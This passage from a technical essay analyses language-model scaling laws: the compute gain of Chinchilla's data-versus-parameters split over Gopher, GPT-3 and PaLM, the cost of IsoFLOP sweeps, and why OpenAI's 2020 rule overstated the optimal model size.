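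Gundlach and colleagues found that the choice of optimizer was worth less than a factor of two in compute in their experiments with small transformers. Their scaling runs compared Adam with plain gradient descent, a bigger change than moving from Adam to AdamW, and the gain hardly varied with scale. A factor of two is therefore a rough upper limit on the optimizer's effect in Chinchilla, but it was not measured at that scale, since their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters.

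The remaining changes probably mattered less:

- DeepMind drew both models' training text from the same collection, but raised the share of books from 27 to 30 per cent and reduced that of general web pages from 48 to 45. Such a small shift is unlikely to explain gains across nearly every test.
- The two tokenizers shared 94 per cent of their vocabulary. DeepMind found that the new one helped with mathematics and chemistry, yet two of Chinchilla's defeats were in college mathematics and mathematical induction.
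- By the 6ND formula, though not by DeepMind's own count, Chinchilla used 17 per cent more compute than Gopher.

The smaller model also had a higher peak learning rate and smaller batches. Developers normally adjust both to a model's size, so these changes are part of following the new rule.

The most direct way to convert the result into compute is to compare the models' losses on text prediction. On the Common Crawl part of the Pile, Gopher's loss was 3.6 per cent higher than Chinchilla's. The same percentage on DeepMind's training text would be a gap of about 0.07 in loss, while the published constants predict 0.056 and the refit only 0.026. Taken at face value, a gap of 0.07 implies a compute gain of about 5 times with the published constants and 8 times with the refit. If the optimizer and the extra precision account for a factor of two, the gain falls to between 2.5 and 4 times.

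This conversion is rough because it assumes that web pages in the Pile behave like the mixture DeepMind trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues also warn that Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text as Gopher, so its training text was more likely to include some of the test passages. Such overlap may explain why the improvement was 16 per cent on old books from Project Gutenberg, compared with a typical 4 per cent. But Videau and colleagues found that the simple loss formula can underestimate the loss of huge models trained on little text, which would also explain why the observed gap is larger than predicted. The comparison therefore makes a gain well below 2 unlikely at Gopher's budget, but it can't distinguish a gain of 2.5 from one of 4.

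### Why benchmark points do not convert into compute

DeepMind put more weight on MMLU and similar tests than on text prediction because it was less worried about those tests overlapping with the training data. But a 7.5-point lead on MMLU doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of compute, because the number of points gained from extra compute varies with the test and with how well the model already does.

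*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper on Meta's language models of that name, provides figures that show this. Meta trained models of 6.7 and 13 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each, and models of 32.5 and 65.2 billion on 1.4 trillion each, so the larger model in each pair used about twice the compute of the smaller. Doubling the compute raised the MMLU score by 11.8 points in the first pair and 5.6 in the second. The next table uses the second pair's gain to convert Chinchilla's lead over Gopher into an equivalent increase in compute.

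| Test | Points gained by doubling compute (LLaMA) | Chinchilla's lead over Gopher | Implied factor in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5.6 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| HellaSwag | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| BoolQ | 2.2 | 4.4 | 4 |
| Winogrande | 1.0 | 4.8 | 28 |
| PIQA | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The estimated difference between the same two DeepMind models thus ranges from nothing to a factor of 28. Winogrande is especially unhelpful because the two larger LLaMA models had similar scores throughout training even though their losses differed. The middle three values in this table are in the same range as the results of the loss calculations, but choosing them for that reason would be circular.

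MMLU scores also depend heavily on training data. Gopher scored 60.0 per cent and GPT-3 43.9, although both were trained on 300 billion tokens and scored almost the same on HellaSwag. Gopher used 1.6 times as much compute, but that is hardly enough to explain a 16-point gap. Touvron and colleagues suggest that the reason may be the very large collection of books that DeepMind used. If so, the difference in data affected the score about twice as much as the change from Gopher to Chinchilla.

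### LLaMA-13B

Meta released LLaMA-13B in February 2023. It trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 13 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 7.8 × 10²² FLOP. GPT-3 used 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4.0 times as much.

LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on most of the tests that Meta reported. It scored 46.9 per cent on MMLU against 43.9, and 47.2 per cent on RACE-h against 45.5. Of the seven common-sense tests with a GPT-3 result, it scored higher on five and slightly lower on PIQA and OpenBookQA. So Meta needed at most a quarter of GPT-3's compute to train a model of about the same quality.

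The better split of compute cannot explain all of that. According to the refit, a model trained with DeepMind's methods and text needs at least 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP to match GPT-3's loss. That is 2.5 times what Meta used, so Meta's other improvements must have reduced the compute needed by at least a factor of 2.5. With the published constants, the minimum is 1.06 × 10²³ FLOP, and the other improvements need only have reduced it by a factor of 1.4. Both figures assume that equal test scores mean equal loss, which is only roughly true.

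Meta also made many other improvements. It used the AdamW optimizer, a simpler method of normalization (keeping the numbers inside the network to a similar scale), the newer SwiGLU activation function, and rotary embeddings, a newer way to tell the model the order of the tokens. It also removed duplicate text and filtered its web pages, partly by using a classifier to find pages similar to those cited by Wikipedia. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of less than a factor of two for each component of this kind that they tested, and they cite a study in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in compute efficiency. The gains overlap, so all the changes they tested since the LSTM gave a combined factor of 7.9, rather than the 21.7 they would get by multiplying the separate gains. Even so, an extra factor of 2.5 is easily plausible, so we can't tell from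 LLaMA-13B which set of constants is right.

Meta was not trying to minimize training compute either, because it wanted small models that would be cheap to run. It trained LLaMA-13B on 77 tokens per parameter, nearly four times the 2022 rule's ratio. According to the refit, this wasted about a sixth of the training compute.

The largest LLaMA gives a similar result against PaLM. It was trained with 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, 4.6 times less than PaLM, and did better on most of the common-sense tests. But it scored six points lower on MMLU, so the two are harder to call equal.

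### MosaicML's estimate and the model it later trained

In September 2022 MosaicML, a start-up that sold training services, announced that a model of GPT-3's quality would cost about $450,000 to train. In *Mosaic LLMs*, Venigalla and Li proposed training a model with 30 billion parameters on 610 billion tokens. That takes 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and GPT-3 took 2.9 times as much.

This estimate comes from the same calculation as the gain, so it isn't independent support for it. MosaicML measured the speed and cost of training on its own systems but took the quality from DeepMind's loss formula. Venigalla and Li define quality as predicted loss and give 2.071 for their model and 2.078 for GPT-3. The constants printed in DeepMind's paper give 2.007 and 2.002, so the inputs must have differed, but either way the two predictions are nearly equal. With the refit, however, MosaicML's model has a predicted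 loss 0.02 higher than GPT-3's, and matching GPT-3 would take about 1.7 times the planned compute.

MosaicML's June 2023 model is a real test. Databricks' *MPT-30B* describes a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 1.05 trillion tokens, well above the 610 billion originally planned. Training used 1.89 × 10²³ FLOP, 60 per cent of GPT-3's compute. The company reported that the model beat GPT-3 on six of nine measures. The refit predicts nearly equal losses for the two models, with a difference of less than 0.002.

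That agreement is partly luck. MPT-30B had newer training text with a lot of computer code and a changed model design, which should have given it some advantage beyond the split. The comparison is also imprecise, because Databricks ran the tests on MPT-30B but copied GPT-3's scores from OpenAI's paper, and small differences in how a question is presented can change a score. The Decoder's *MPT-30B*, a news report from the time, cautioned that the company's claims were difficult to verify.

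### How the experiments compare with the calculations

| Cheaper model | Older model | Factor less compute used | Calculated gain, refit | Calculated gain, published constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | GPT-3 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| MPT-30B | GPT-3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| LLaMA-65B | PaLM | 4.6 | 1.7 | 3.6 |

The third column includes every improvement the later developers made, while the last two cover only the split between parameters and tokens. The third column should therefore have the largest number in each row, and it does except for MPT-30B with the published constants. If the gain at GPT-3's budget had been 3, a model with MPT-30B's compute and better data should have beaten GPT-3 comfortably, but MPT-30B beat it on only six of nine measures. This is mild evidence for the refit. However, the Common Crawl comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher suggests a gain above the refit's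 2.0, and it is better controlled because one laboratory trained both models on the same collection of text.

In both the calculations and the experiments, the gain was small at 10²¹ FLOP and probably between 2 and 4 at Gopher's budget. At GPT-3's budget it was lower, perhaps 1.5 to 3, because GPT-3's split was less extreme. None of the experiments tests the gains above 5 that come from a literal reading of the 2020 formula.

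## Experiments on the cost of finding the rule again

A rival that doubted the 2020 rule could have tested it with an IsoFLOP sweep on small models, using well under 1 per cent of the compute that DeepMind spent on Chinchilla. The hard part was running the sweep properly. OpenAI had also derived the 2020 rule from small models, and experiments published in 2024 show that a team copying OpenAI's settings would have got much the same answer.

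### How an IsoFLOP sweep works

The sweep has six steps. The examples use a budget of 10²⁰ FLOP, about a three-thousandth of GPT-3's.

1. Choose several compute budgets, each larger than the last by roughly the same factor. Hoffmann and colleagues used nine, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.
2. Choose about seven model sizes for each budget. The 6ND formula then fixes the number of training tokens. With 10²⁰ FLOP, a model with 0.4 billion parameters can train on 42 billion tokens, and one with 4 billion parameters on only about 4 billion.
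3. Train every model and record its final loss.
4. For each budget, plot loss against the logarithm of model size. The points form a valley. Fit a parabola to them and read off the size at its lowest point.
5. Plot these best sizes against compute, with both axes logarithmic, and fit a straight line. Its slope is the exponent in the rule, which is 0.73 for the 2020 rule and about 0.5 for the 2022 rule.
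6. Extend the line to the budget of the large model and read off its size.

Loss changes little with model size near the optimum. At 10²⁰ FLOP, Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of DeepMind's loss formula puts the best size at 0.85 billion parameters. A model twice or half that size would have a loss about 0.02 higher, which is easy to measure because chance differences between identical runs are around 0.003. A model 20 per cent too large would have a loss less than 0.002 higher, so no single comparison can locate the minimum that precisely, though fitting a curve through seven points helps.

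Finding the best model size at a single compute budget also gives almost no evidence about which rule is right. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the 2020 formula gives a best size of 0.9 or 1.4 billion parameters, depending on how compute is counted, and the lower figure almost matches the refit. The two rules differ in how fast the best size grows with compute, so testing a wide range of budgets matters more than reaching a high one.

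### What a sweep costs

The cost of DeepMind's sweep depends on the spacing of its budgets and the number of models at each. The following estimate is a new calculation that assumes even spacing, by a factor of 2.17, and seven models per budget. Training one model at every budget takes

6 × 10¹⁸ × (1 + 2.17 + 2.17² + … + 2.17⁸) ≈ 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP,

and seven at every budget take 3.9 × 10²² FLOP. That is about 7 per cent of Chinchilla's compute. With ten models per budget it would be about 10 per cent. More than half of the total goes on the highest budget, so lowering the ceiling saves a great deal.

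Now cap the sweep at 10²⁰ FLOP and halve the budget eight times, which again gives nine budgets:

7 × 10²⁰ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/256) ≈ 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

This sweep takes 0.24 per cent of Chinchilla's compute. The four lowest budgets use only 3 per cent of the sweep's total, so extending the range downwards adds very little. There would also have been enough text, since no model in the sweep needs much more than 40 billion tokens and OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on 300 billion.

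Converting operations into chip time requires a realistic speed. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reports 22,300 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips for 3.03 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is 3.8 × 10¹³ operations per second, or 12 per cent of the chip's rated peak. Small models use chips inefficiently, and a well-organized run of larger models might reach 40 per cent. The ranges in the table cover speeds between these two. The assumed prices are $4 per hour for an A100 in 2021 and $3 per hour for an H100, which is about three times as fast, in 2026. The costs are proportional to these prices.

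| Highest budget in the sweep | Total compute, FLOP | Share of Chinchilla's compute | A100-hours | Cost in 2021 | H100-hours | Cost in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 0.03% | 340–1,100 | $1,400–4,500 | 110–360 | $300–1,100 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 0.2% | 3,100–10,300 | $12,000–41,000 | 1,000–3,300 | $3,000–10,000 |
| 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3.9 × 10²² | 7% | 87,000–290,000 | $350,000–1.1 million | 27,000–91,000 | $80,000–270,000 |

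Under the same assumptions, training Chinchilla at 40 per cent of peak speed would have cost about $5 million in 2021. Paying the people running the middle sweep would probably have cost more than the chips.

The first row is a sweep that Porian and colleagues actually ran, with twelve budgets. It took little compute partly because they kept the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) constant, which lets one run provide a loss measurement at every budget it passes through. When the learning rate falls towards the end of training, each budget needs its own set of runs, and the same sweep used 2.99 × 10²⁰ FLOP, almost exactly double.

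A clean sweep is only the last stage of a research project, however. The 22,300 hours cover all the experiments behind their paper, about 20 times the compute of that sweep, and would have cost $89,000 in 2021 at the assumed price. The compute was still only about 1 per cent of GPT-3's, and the team, from three academic institutions, never used more than 32 chips for a single run.

### Why a small sweep can confirm the wrong rule

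The 2020 rule stood for about 26 months, which is odd if a sweep was so cheap. One explanation may be that the rule itself had come from small runs. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that many of OpenAI's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, whereas most of theirs had more than 500 million. A rival planning to correct OpenAI's rule with a cheaper version of the same experiment would have needed some reason to expect a different answer.

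Porian and colleagues tested this directly. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, at budgets from 1.25 × 10¹⁶ to 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly OpenAI's range. They used two collections of text. RefinedWeb consists of web pages, and OpenWebText2 comes from Reddit and resembles OpenAI's data. Their model design was newer than OpenAI's, but they matched OpenAI's batch size (the amount of text processed before each parameter update) and learning-rate schedule. They then corrected one thing at a time.

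| Setup | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Growth in best model size for 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's settings | 0.835 | 0.864 | 6.8 |
| Last layer counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 5.1 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.602 | 0.603 | 4.0 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 3.7 |
| Optimizer tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 3.1 |

The last column follows from the RefinedWeb exponents. OpenAI's comparable figure for the first row is 0.88, which it measured before adjusting the exponent to 0.73.

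Models of the same sizes, trained on the same text with similar budgets, thus supported either rule, depending on the settings. A researcher could not have spotted the problem from the quality of the fit. On RefinedWeb, the straight line explained 99.9 per cent of the variation in best size with OpenAI's settings and 99.7 per cent with the corrected ones. A team that faithfully repeated the 2020 experiment would have seen an almost perfect line with a slope far above 0.5, and would have had good reason to stop looking.

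Something like this happened in a 2020 study led by Tom Henighan, one of the researchers behind the original rule. Porian and colleagues note that the study found exponents close to 0.73 for several kinds of data. It also left out the last layer and used the long warm-up.

### What went wrong in 2020

#### The missing last layer

A language model's last layer turns its internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI left that layer out when it counted parameters and compute. The omission hardly matters for a large model, but in a small model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this layer holds most of the parameters. It holds 94 per cent of the parameters that Porian and colleagues count in their smallest model and 8 per cent in their largest.

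Leaving part of the model out of the count makes the fitted line between compute and the best model size too steep. Suppose compute rises a hundredfold and the best size rises tenfold, as under the 2022 rule. If the share of the model that researchers count rises from 30 to 90 per cent over that range, the counted size rises thirtyfold and the counted compute three-hundredfold. The exponent is then 0.60 instead of 0.50.

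Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached the same diagnosis by calculation. They started from DeepMind's loss formula and worked out how many parameters a model of each size has outside its embeddings, which store a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. For a model with 10 million other parameters, the embeddings make up about half the total. They simulated training for 20 models in OpenAI's size range, left out the embeddings, as OpenAI had, and fitted a line. The slope was 0.74 with DeepMind's constants and 0.78 with Besiroglu and colleagues' refit. So if DeepMind's formula is right, OpenAI should have found roughly the 0.73 that it published.

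Pearce and Song checked this by training five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. From the same runs, they got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Training all five models at four learning rates each takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND formula, or roughly an hour on one A100 at the speed in Porian and colleagues' logs.

The experiment is weak evidence that the 2022 rule could have been found again at such a low cost. The smallest model was almost all embeddings, because the vocabulary had 50,257 tokens and storing just 16 numbers for each takes 0.8 million parameters. The models also saw only 16 tokens of text at a time. Without DeepMind's result to compare with, nobody would have based a large training run on these five models. The simulation could not have led to rediscovery either, because it starts from DeepMind's formula,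 which a lab keeping the rule secret would not have published.

#### A warm-up too long for small models

Training usually begins with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. OpenAI's warm-up lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 5 million parameters needs only 100 million tokens, so its training would end less than a fifteenth of the way through the warm-up.

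Small models in such an experiment do best if they train for longer than would otherwise be best, because they have to get through the warm-up. This inflates the best number of tokens at low budgets. The number then grows only slowly as budgets rise, so nearly all the extra compute appears to belong in a larger model. With OpenAI's settings, the best ratio in the RefinedWeb runs fell from over 1,500 tokens per parameter to 8 as budgets rose. With all the corrections, it stayed between 14 and 16.

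Porian and colleagues set the warm-up's length in tokens equal to the model's number of parameters, and the exponent fell by another 0.1. They also noticed evidence of the warm-up problem in a chart in OpenAI's paper. For many budgets, the best number of training steps was below or close to the 3,000 steps of warm-up, so a careful reader could have spotted the problem in 2020 without training any models.

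#### Untuned optimizer settings

OpenAI used batches of about half a million tokens for every model. At the lowest budgets, the best small models therefore received only a few hundred parameter updates. OpenAI saw this problem and corrected for it afterwards with a formula, which lowered the exponent from the measured 0.88 to 0.73. At Chinchilla's budget, the uncorrected law gives a model with 3.8 trillion parameters and the corrected law gives one with 0.8 trillion, while Chinchilla itself had 70 billion.

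Porian and colleagues searched for good settings instead, using 642 short training runs on models of up to 221 million parameters. The best batch size for their smallest model was about 41,000 tokens, a thirteenth of OpenAI's, and its best learning rate was five times the best rate for their largest model. At small batch sizes they also had to change the β₂ setting, which controls how long the size of past adjustments influences the optimizer. With these settings, the exponent fell to about 0.5. The search took 2.04 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a third more than a single sweep at a constant learning rate.

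They then put two of the old mistakes back, using the long warm-up and leaving the last layer out of the count, but kept the tuned settings. The exponent was 0.717, close to the 0.73 that OpenAI published. OpenAI's formula had therefore dealt with the batch size fairly well, and the error in the published rule came mostly from the count and the warm-up.

In Pearce and Song's experiments with five small models, using the best learning rate for each model instead of one rate for all also lowered the exponent from 0.58 to 0.49. Pearce and Song did not identify the warm-up as a cause. Porian and colleagues think this is why Pearce and Song's calculation gives an exponent near 0.73 rather than near the 0.88 that OpenAI first measured.

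A coincidence helped to hide these problems. The long warm-up and large batches made small models look worse than they were, while the incomplete count made their training appear to use less compute than it did. Porian and colleagues found that the two effects nearly cancel in the plot of lowest loss against compute, so the curve from OpenAI's settings lies almost on top of the corrected one. A laboratory that checked only whether its models reached the expected loss for their compute would have found little wrong.

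#### The disputed role of learning-rate decay

DeepMind's own explanation was different and concerned the learning rate, which laboratories normally lower over the course of a run. OpenAI had planned this decay for runs of about 130 billion tokens, whatever length of training it wanted to measure. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that a loss reading taken early in such a run is too high, because a run planned to end at that point would already have lowered its learning rate. If so, OpenAI underestimated what a model can learn from a shorter run. In DeepMind's tests, planning a decay more than 25 per cent longer than the actual training run clearly raised the final loss.

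In the 2024 studies, learning-rate decay lowered the loss but barely changed the best model size. No compute budget in Porian and colleagues' sweeps required more than 10 billion tokens, so OpenAI's schedule would have lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5 per cent, leaving it effectively constant. Matching the decay to each run moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and their final setup reached 0.5 without decay. Pearce and Song found that switching from OpenAI's kind of schedule to DeepMind's raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, although DeepMind's argument implies it should fall.

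The disagreement is partly about what DeepMind meant by the learning-rate schedule, which includes both warm-up and decay. Porian and colleagues accept that one could read DeepMind's explanation as covering both, and on that reading DeepMind was partly right. They take the explanation to mean only the decay, because that is all DeepMind varied in its supporting experiment. Neither 2024 study trained models at DeepMind's budgets, where decay lowers the loss more. The evidence against DeepMind's explanation is therefore strongest at the scale where OpenAI worked, which is the scale that matters for explaining OpenAI's mistake.

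The dispute also shows that a laboratory could get the right rule without knowing why the old one was wrong. DeepMind used larger models, counted all the parameters and matched the schedule to each run. Several of OpenAI's problems shrink with scale, because the last layer becomes a smaller part of the model and a fixed warm-up takes up less of the run. A rival could have avoided these problems by running an expensive large-scale sweep, but on a small budget it would have had to notice them.

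### Which mistakes change the answer

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, give a more general account of which errors a sweep can tolerate. They deliberately changed the parameter counts in the data from DeepMind's runs and refitted the loss formula, without training any models.

They started from an inconsistency in DeepMind's paper, which lists the dimensions and parameter counts of 50 models. All 50 counts differ from what the standard formula gives for those dimensions, by 7.4 per cent on average and 15.2 per cent at most. A slightly different formula for one part of the model reproduces 44 of the 50 counts. The best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter with every version of the counts.

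Schaeffer and colleagues then tried larger errors. Multiplying every parameter count by the same factor changes the best ratio of tokens to parameters, but the two should still grow equally with compute. Random errors mostly increase the uncertainty. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters does much more harm, because it changes small models by a larger proportion than big ones. When they subtracted about 40 million parameters from every model, which is nearly all of the smallest one, the fitted α fell to 0.199. Combined with the refit's β of 0.366, that gives an exponent for model size of about 0.65 instead of 0.51.

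This is the same kind of error as leaving out the last layer. A rival could have been careless about many details and still found the 2022 rule, as long as its errors affected small and large models in the same proportion. The study supports the rule but doesn't show how much it would cost to find independently, since it reuses data that a secretive laboratory would have kept private.

### What a cheap sweep can establish

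A sweep capped at 10²⁰ FLOP can show that the 2020 exponent is too high. Porian and colleagues assume that each estimate of the best model size is uncertain by at least about 12 per cent. If that minimum uncertainty is the only source of error, five budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP give the exponent with a standard error of 0.05, and nine budgets starting at 4 × 10¹⁷ reduce the standard error to 0.02. The exponents of the two rules differ by 0.23, so even five budgets would be enough to tell them apart.

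The lower budgets narrow the error but bring back the problems of 2020. The refit formula and OpenAI's warm-up of 1.57 billion tokens show how quickly:

| Budget, FLOP | Best model size | Best number of tokens | Share of training spent in OpenAI's warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 850 million | 20 billion | 8% |
| 6 × 10¹⁸ | 206 million | 5.1 billion | 31% |
| 4 × 10¹⁷ | 50 million | 1.3 billion | all of it |

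The last layer follows the same pattern. In models like those of Porian and colleagues, it holds less than a tenth of the parameters at the top of this range and nearly half at the bottom. Over the five higher budgets, leaving it out would raise the exponent by only about 0.02. So a rival that knew nothing about the mistakes of 2020 should have spent its money on the higher budgets and accepted a less precise estimate of the exponent.

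A cheap sweep can't find the exact optimum for a large model. Chinchilla's budget is almost 6,000 times 10²⁰ FLOP, and a small error in the slope grows when extrapolated that far. With the standard errors above, the predicted size for Chinchilla's budget is uncertain by a factor of about 1.7 with five budgets and 1.3 with nine. Porian and colleagues did better, with a final RefinedWeb sweep that stopped at a budget some 23,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's and predicted a best size within 15 per cent of Chinchilla's real one.

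The estimates can also have errors that aren't statistical. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the line bends slightly at high compute, so small runs overestimate the best size of large models. Their exponent was 0.50 on one collection of web pages and 0.53 on computer code. Porian and colleagues measured 0.518 on OpenWebText2 and report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, got 0.578 on the same dataset. They suspect that DeepSeek's models saw the same text repeatedly. That difference in exponent alone changes the estimated best size by a factor of 1.7 when extrapolated from 10²⁰ FLOP to Chinchilla's budget. Even after a sweep costing nearly 30 times as much as the capped one, DeepMind could only narrow the best size for Gopher's compute to between 40 and 70 billion parameters.

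Predicting the loss of a large model is harder still. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, fitted DeepMind's formula to several published sets of training runs, leaving out the tenth of runs that used the most compute, and predicted the loss of those runs. The typical error was about 2 per cent on DeepMind's data and 10 per cent on runs from Porian and colleagues that followed an OpenAI-style schedule. Even the smaller error is too large for estimating the compute-equivalent gain, so a rival could not have used a small sweep to work out how much it was losing. A poor prediction is still useful as a sign of bad settings, because in Porian and colleagues' experiments the curve of lowest loss at each budget predicted larger runs well only after they had tuned the optimizer.

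Most of this uncertainty hardly matters to a laboratory deciding what to train next. Under the refit, a model twice the best size wastes about a sixth of its compute, and one 1.5 times the best size wastes about 6 per cent. Following the 2020 rule at Gopher's scale wasted half or more of the compute, so even a rough correction in the right direction would have recovered most of the gain.

### Why knowing that a correction exists lowers the cost

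Everyone who has repeated DeepMind's experiment since 2022 knew what answer to expect, which probably makes rediscovery look easier than it was. Porian and colleagues had a target of 0.5 and could keep looking for mistakes until they reached it. A team in 2021 with an exponent of 0.7 would not have known that it had more mistakes to find. Porian and colleagues also tuned their optimizer on models trained with DeepMind's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, which they acknowledge could have favoured DeepMind's answer. But they estimate that perfect tuning would have changed the exponent by less than 0.032, and the same settings worked on a second collection of text, so the result looks sound.

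A search planned with hindsight would also take less compute. Porian and colleagues calculate that they could have found similar optimizer settings with models of up to 57 million parameters, using 1.44 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a fourteenth of the compute their actual search took.

If the scaling law had stayed secret, a rival would have had neither the target nor the list of mistakes. A rumour that OpenAI's 2020 rule was wrong would have supplied part of both, by giving the rival a reason to pay for the sweep and to distrust a result that agreed with that rule.

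A rumour that also gave the direction, smaller models and more text, would make the sweep almost unnecessary. A rival with GPT-3's budget could have halved the number of parameters to 88 billion and doubled the training text to 600 billion tokens without running any experiments, needing only the extra text. The secret-holder's gain over that rival would then have fallen from 1.6 to 1.1 by the refit, and from 3.0 to 1.6 with DeepMind's published constants.

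## The historical record of who found the rule and when

DeepMind is the only laboratory known to have found the 2022 rule on its own. DeepMind published it 26 months after OpenAI published the rule it replaced. During those months, OpenAI, AI21 Labs, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google trained very large models on far too little text. OpenAI may have noticed part of the problem by September 2021, but the evidence is disputed notes from a question-and-answer session.

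### The timeline

| Date | Event | Training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | OpenAI publishes the 2020 rule | – |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes GPT-3 | 1.7 |
| August 2021 | AI21 Labs releases Jurassic-1 | 1.7 |
| September 2021 | OpenAI's chief executive reportedly describes plans for GPT-4 | – |
| October 2021 | Microsoft and Nvidia announce MT-NLG | 0.5 |
| December 2021 | DeepMind publishes Gopher | 1.1 |
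| January 2022 | Google publishes LaMDA, a model for conversation | 1.2 |
| 29 March 2022 | DeepMind publishes the 2022 rule and Chinchilla | 20 |
| April 2022 | Google publishes PaLM | 1.4 |
| July 2022 | BigScience, a research collaboration, releases BLOOM | 2.1 |
| September 2022 | MosaicML announces a plan for a GPT-3-quality model | 20 |
| February 2023 | Meta releases LLaMA (ratio for the largest model) | 21 |
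| May 2023 | Google reports its own check of the rule, with PaLM 2 | not disclosed |
| June 2023 | MosaicML releases MPT-30B | 35 |

Until March 2022, labs kept making language models larger but hardly changed the amount of training text. MT-NLG had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and was trained on a tenth fewer tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues count only 168 billion training tokens for LaMDA, which had 137 billion parameters. They estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters, about the size of MT-NLG, is optimal only with about 60 times Gopher's compute and 11 trillion tokens of text. MT-NLG was trained with less than twice Gopher's compute. Nvidia's researchers were already discussing a model with a trillion parameters trained on 450 billion tokens, whereas the 2022 rule would give a model of that size about 21 trillion.

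Another reason OpenAI and DeepMind missed the mistake is that they trained every model in the GPT-3 and Gopher families on 300 billion tokens. The smallest Gopher model that Rae and colleagues trained, with 44 million parameters, had about 6,800 tokens per parameter, and the largest had about 1.1. Comparing such models shows how much a larger model helps when the amount of text stays the same, but not whether using the compute for more text would have helped more. Many researchers who wanted cheaper training were instead working on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The largest of these had over a trillion parameters.

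The publication dates make the old practice seem to have lasted slightly longer than it did. A lab chooses a model's size before training starts and may publish the model a year or more later. The models published in late 2021 and early 2022 are therefore good evidence of what their developers believed when they planned them, perhaps in early or mid-2021. One of those labs could have changed its mind by the end of 2021 without the public knowing.

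### Public warnings before 2022

The clearest warning was in OpenAI's 2020 paper. Its researchers had fitted one formula for how loss falls with compute, and another for how loss falls with the amount of text when text is the limiting factor:

- With the best use of compute, loss falls as C^−0.050.
- With limited text, loss can fall no faster than D^−0.095.
- Under the 2020 rule, the number of tokens grows only as C^0.26.

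Substituting the third line into the second gives a limit that falls as C^(−0.095 × 0.26), or about C^−0.025. The loss predicted by the first formula falls twice as fast, so at some budget it must drop lower than is possible with that much text. This crossing, at roughly a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, is why the paper warns that its rule must fail at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days. The paper's rounded constants put the crossing nearer 100,000, at the top of the stated range.

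OpenAI's researchers thought the crossing was far off because it was several orders of magnitude beyond the models they had tested. But GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days a few months later. The researchers also suggested that a model at the crossing might have learned everything reliable that text can teach, in which case the crossing marked the highest performance transformers could reach. A reader who accepted this explanation had no reason to look for the mistake, which was in how the rule divided compute.

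The same passage contained a more direct hint. To avoid overfitting, where a model learns peculiarities of its training text that don't carry over to new text, the paper's formulas required the dataset to grow as C^0.54. Under the 2020 rule, it grew only as C^0.26. With a thousand times as much compute, a lab would need 42 times as much text to avoid overfitting, but the rule would provide only 6 times as much. The 0.54 is close to the 2022 rule's exponent for tokens, partly by coincidence, because the calculation assumed the 2020 rule's model sizes. The calculation still implied that large models would soon be short of text.

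The paper also contained two smaller clues that were easier to miss. OpenAI's researchers noted that their trend was less clear when they included embeddings in a model's parameter count. Leaving the embeddings out later turned out to be one cause of the error. They also mentioned that Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu had found in 2017 that the dataset should grow faster than the model, the reverse of OpenAI's finding. The two studies used different models and addressed somewhat different questions, but nobody had explained the disagreement.

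The mathematics needed for the correction was public too. In 2019 Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues, in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, modelled a network's error as a constant plus one term that shrinks with model size and another that shrinks with the amount of data. DeepMind's loss formula has the same form, and anyone could have used the 2019 version to derive the equations for the best split of compute. But Rosenfeld and colleagues wanted to predict the error of larger networks, not divide a training budget, and their language datasets were far smaller than GPT-3's. They also varied the size of the dataset rather than how long a model trained on fresh text. A rival could have used their formula but would have had to get the constants elsewhere.

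DeepMind itself published a later hint in December 2021. A team led by Sebastian Borgeaud, also a lead author on the Chinchilla paper, built a language model that looks up passages in a large database as it works. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that this effectively increases the text seen in training about tenfold, and that its success suggested data mattered more than people had thought.

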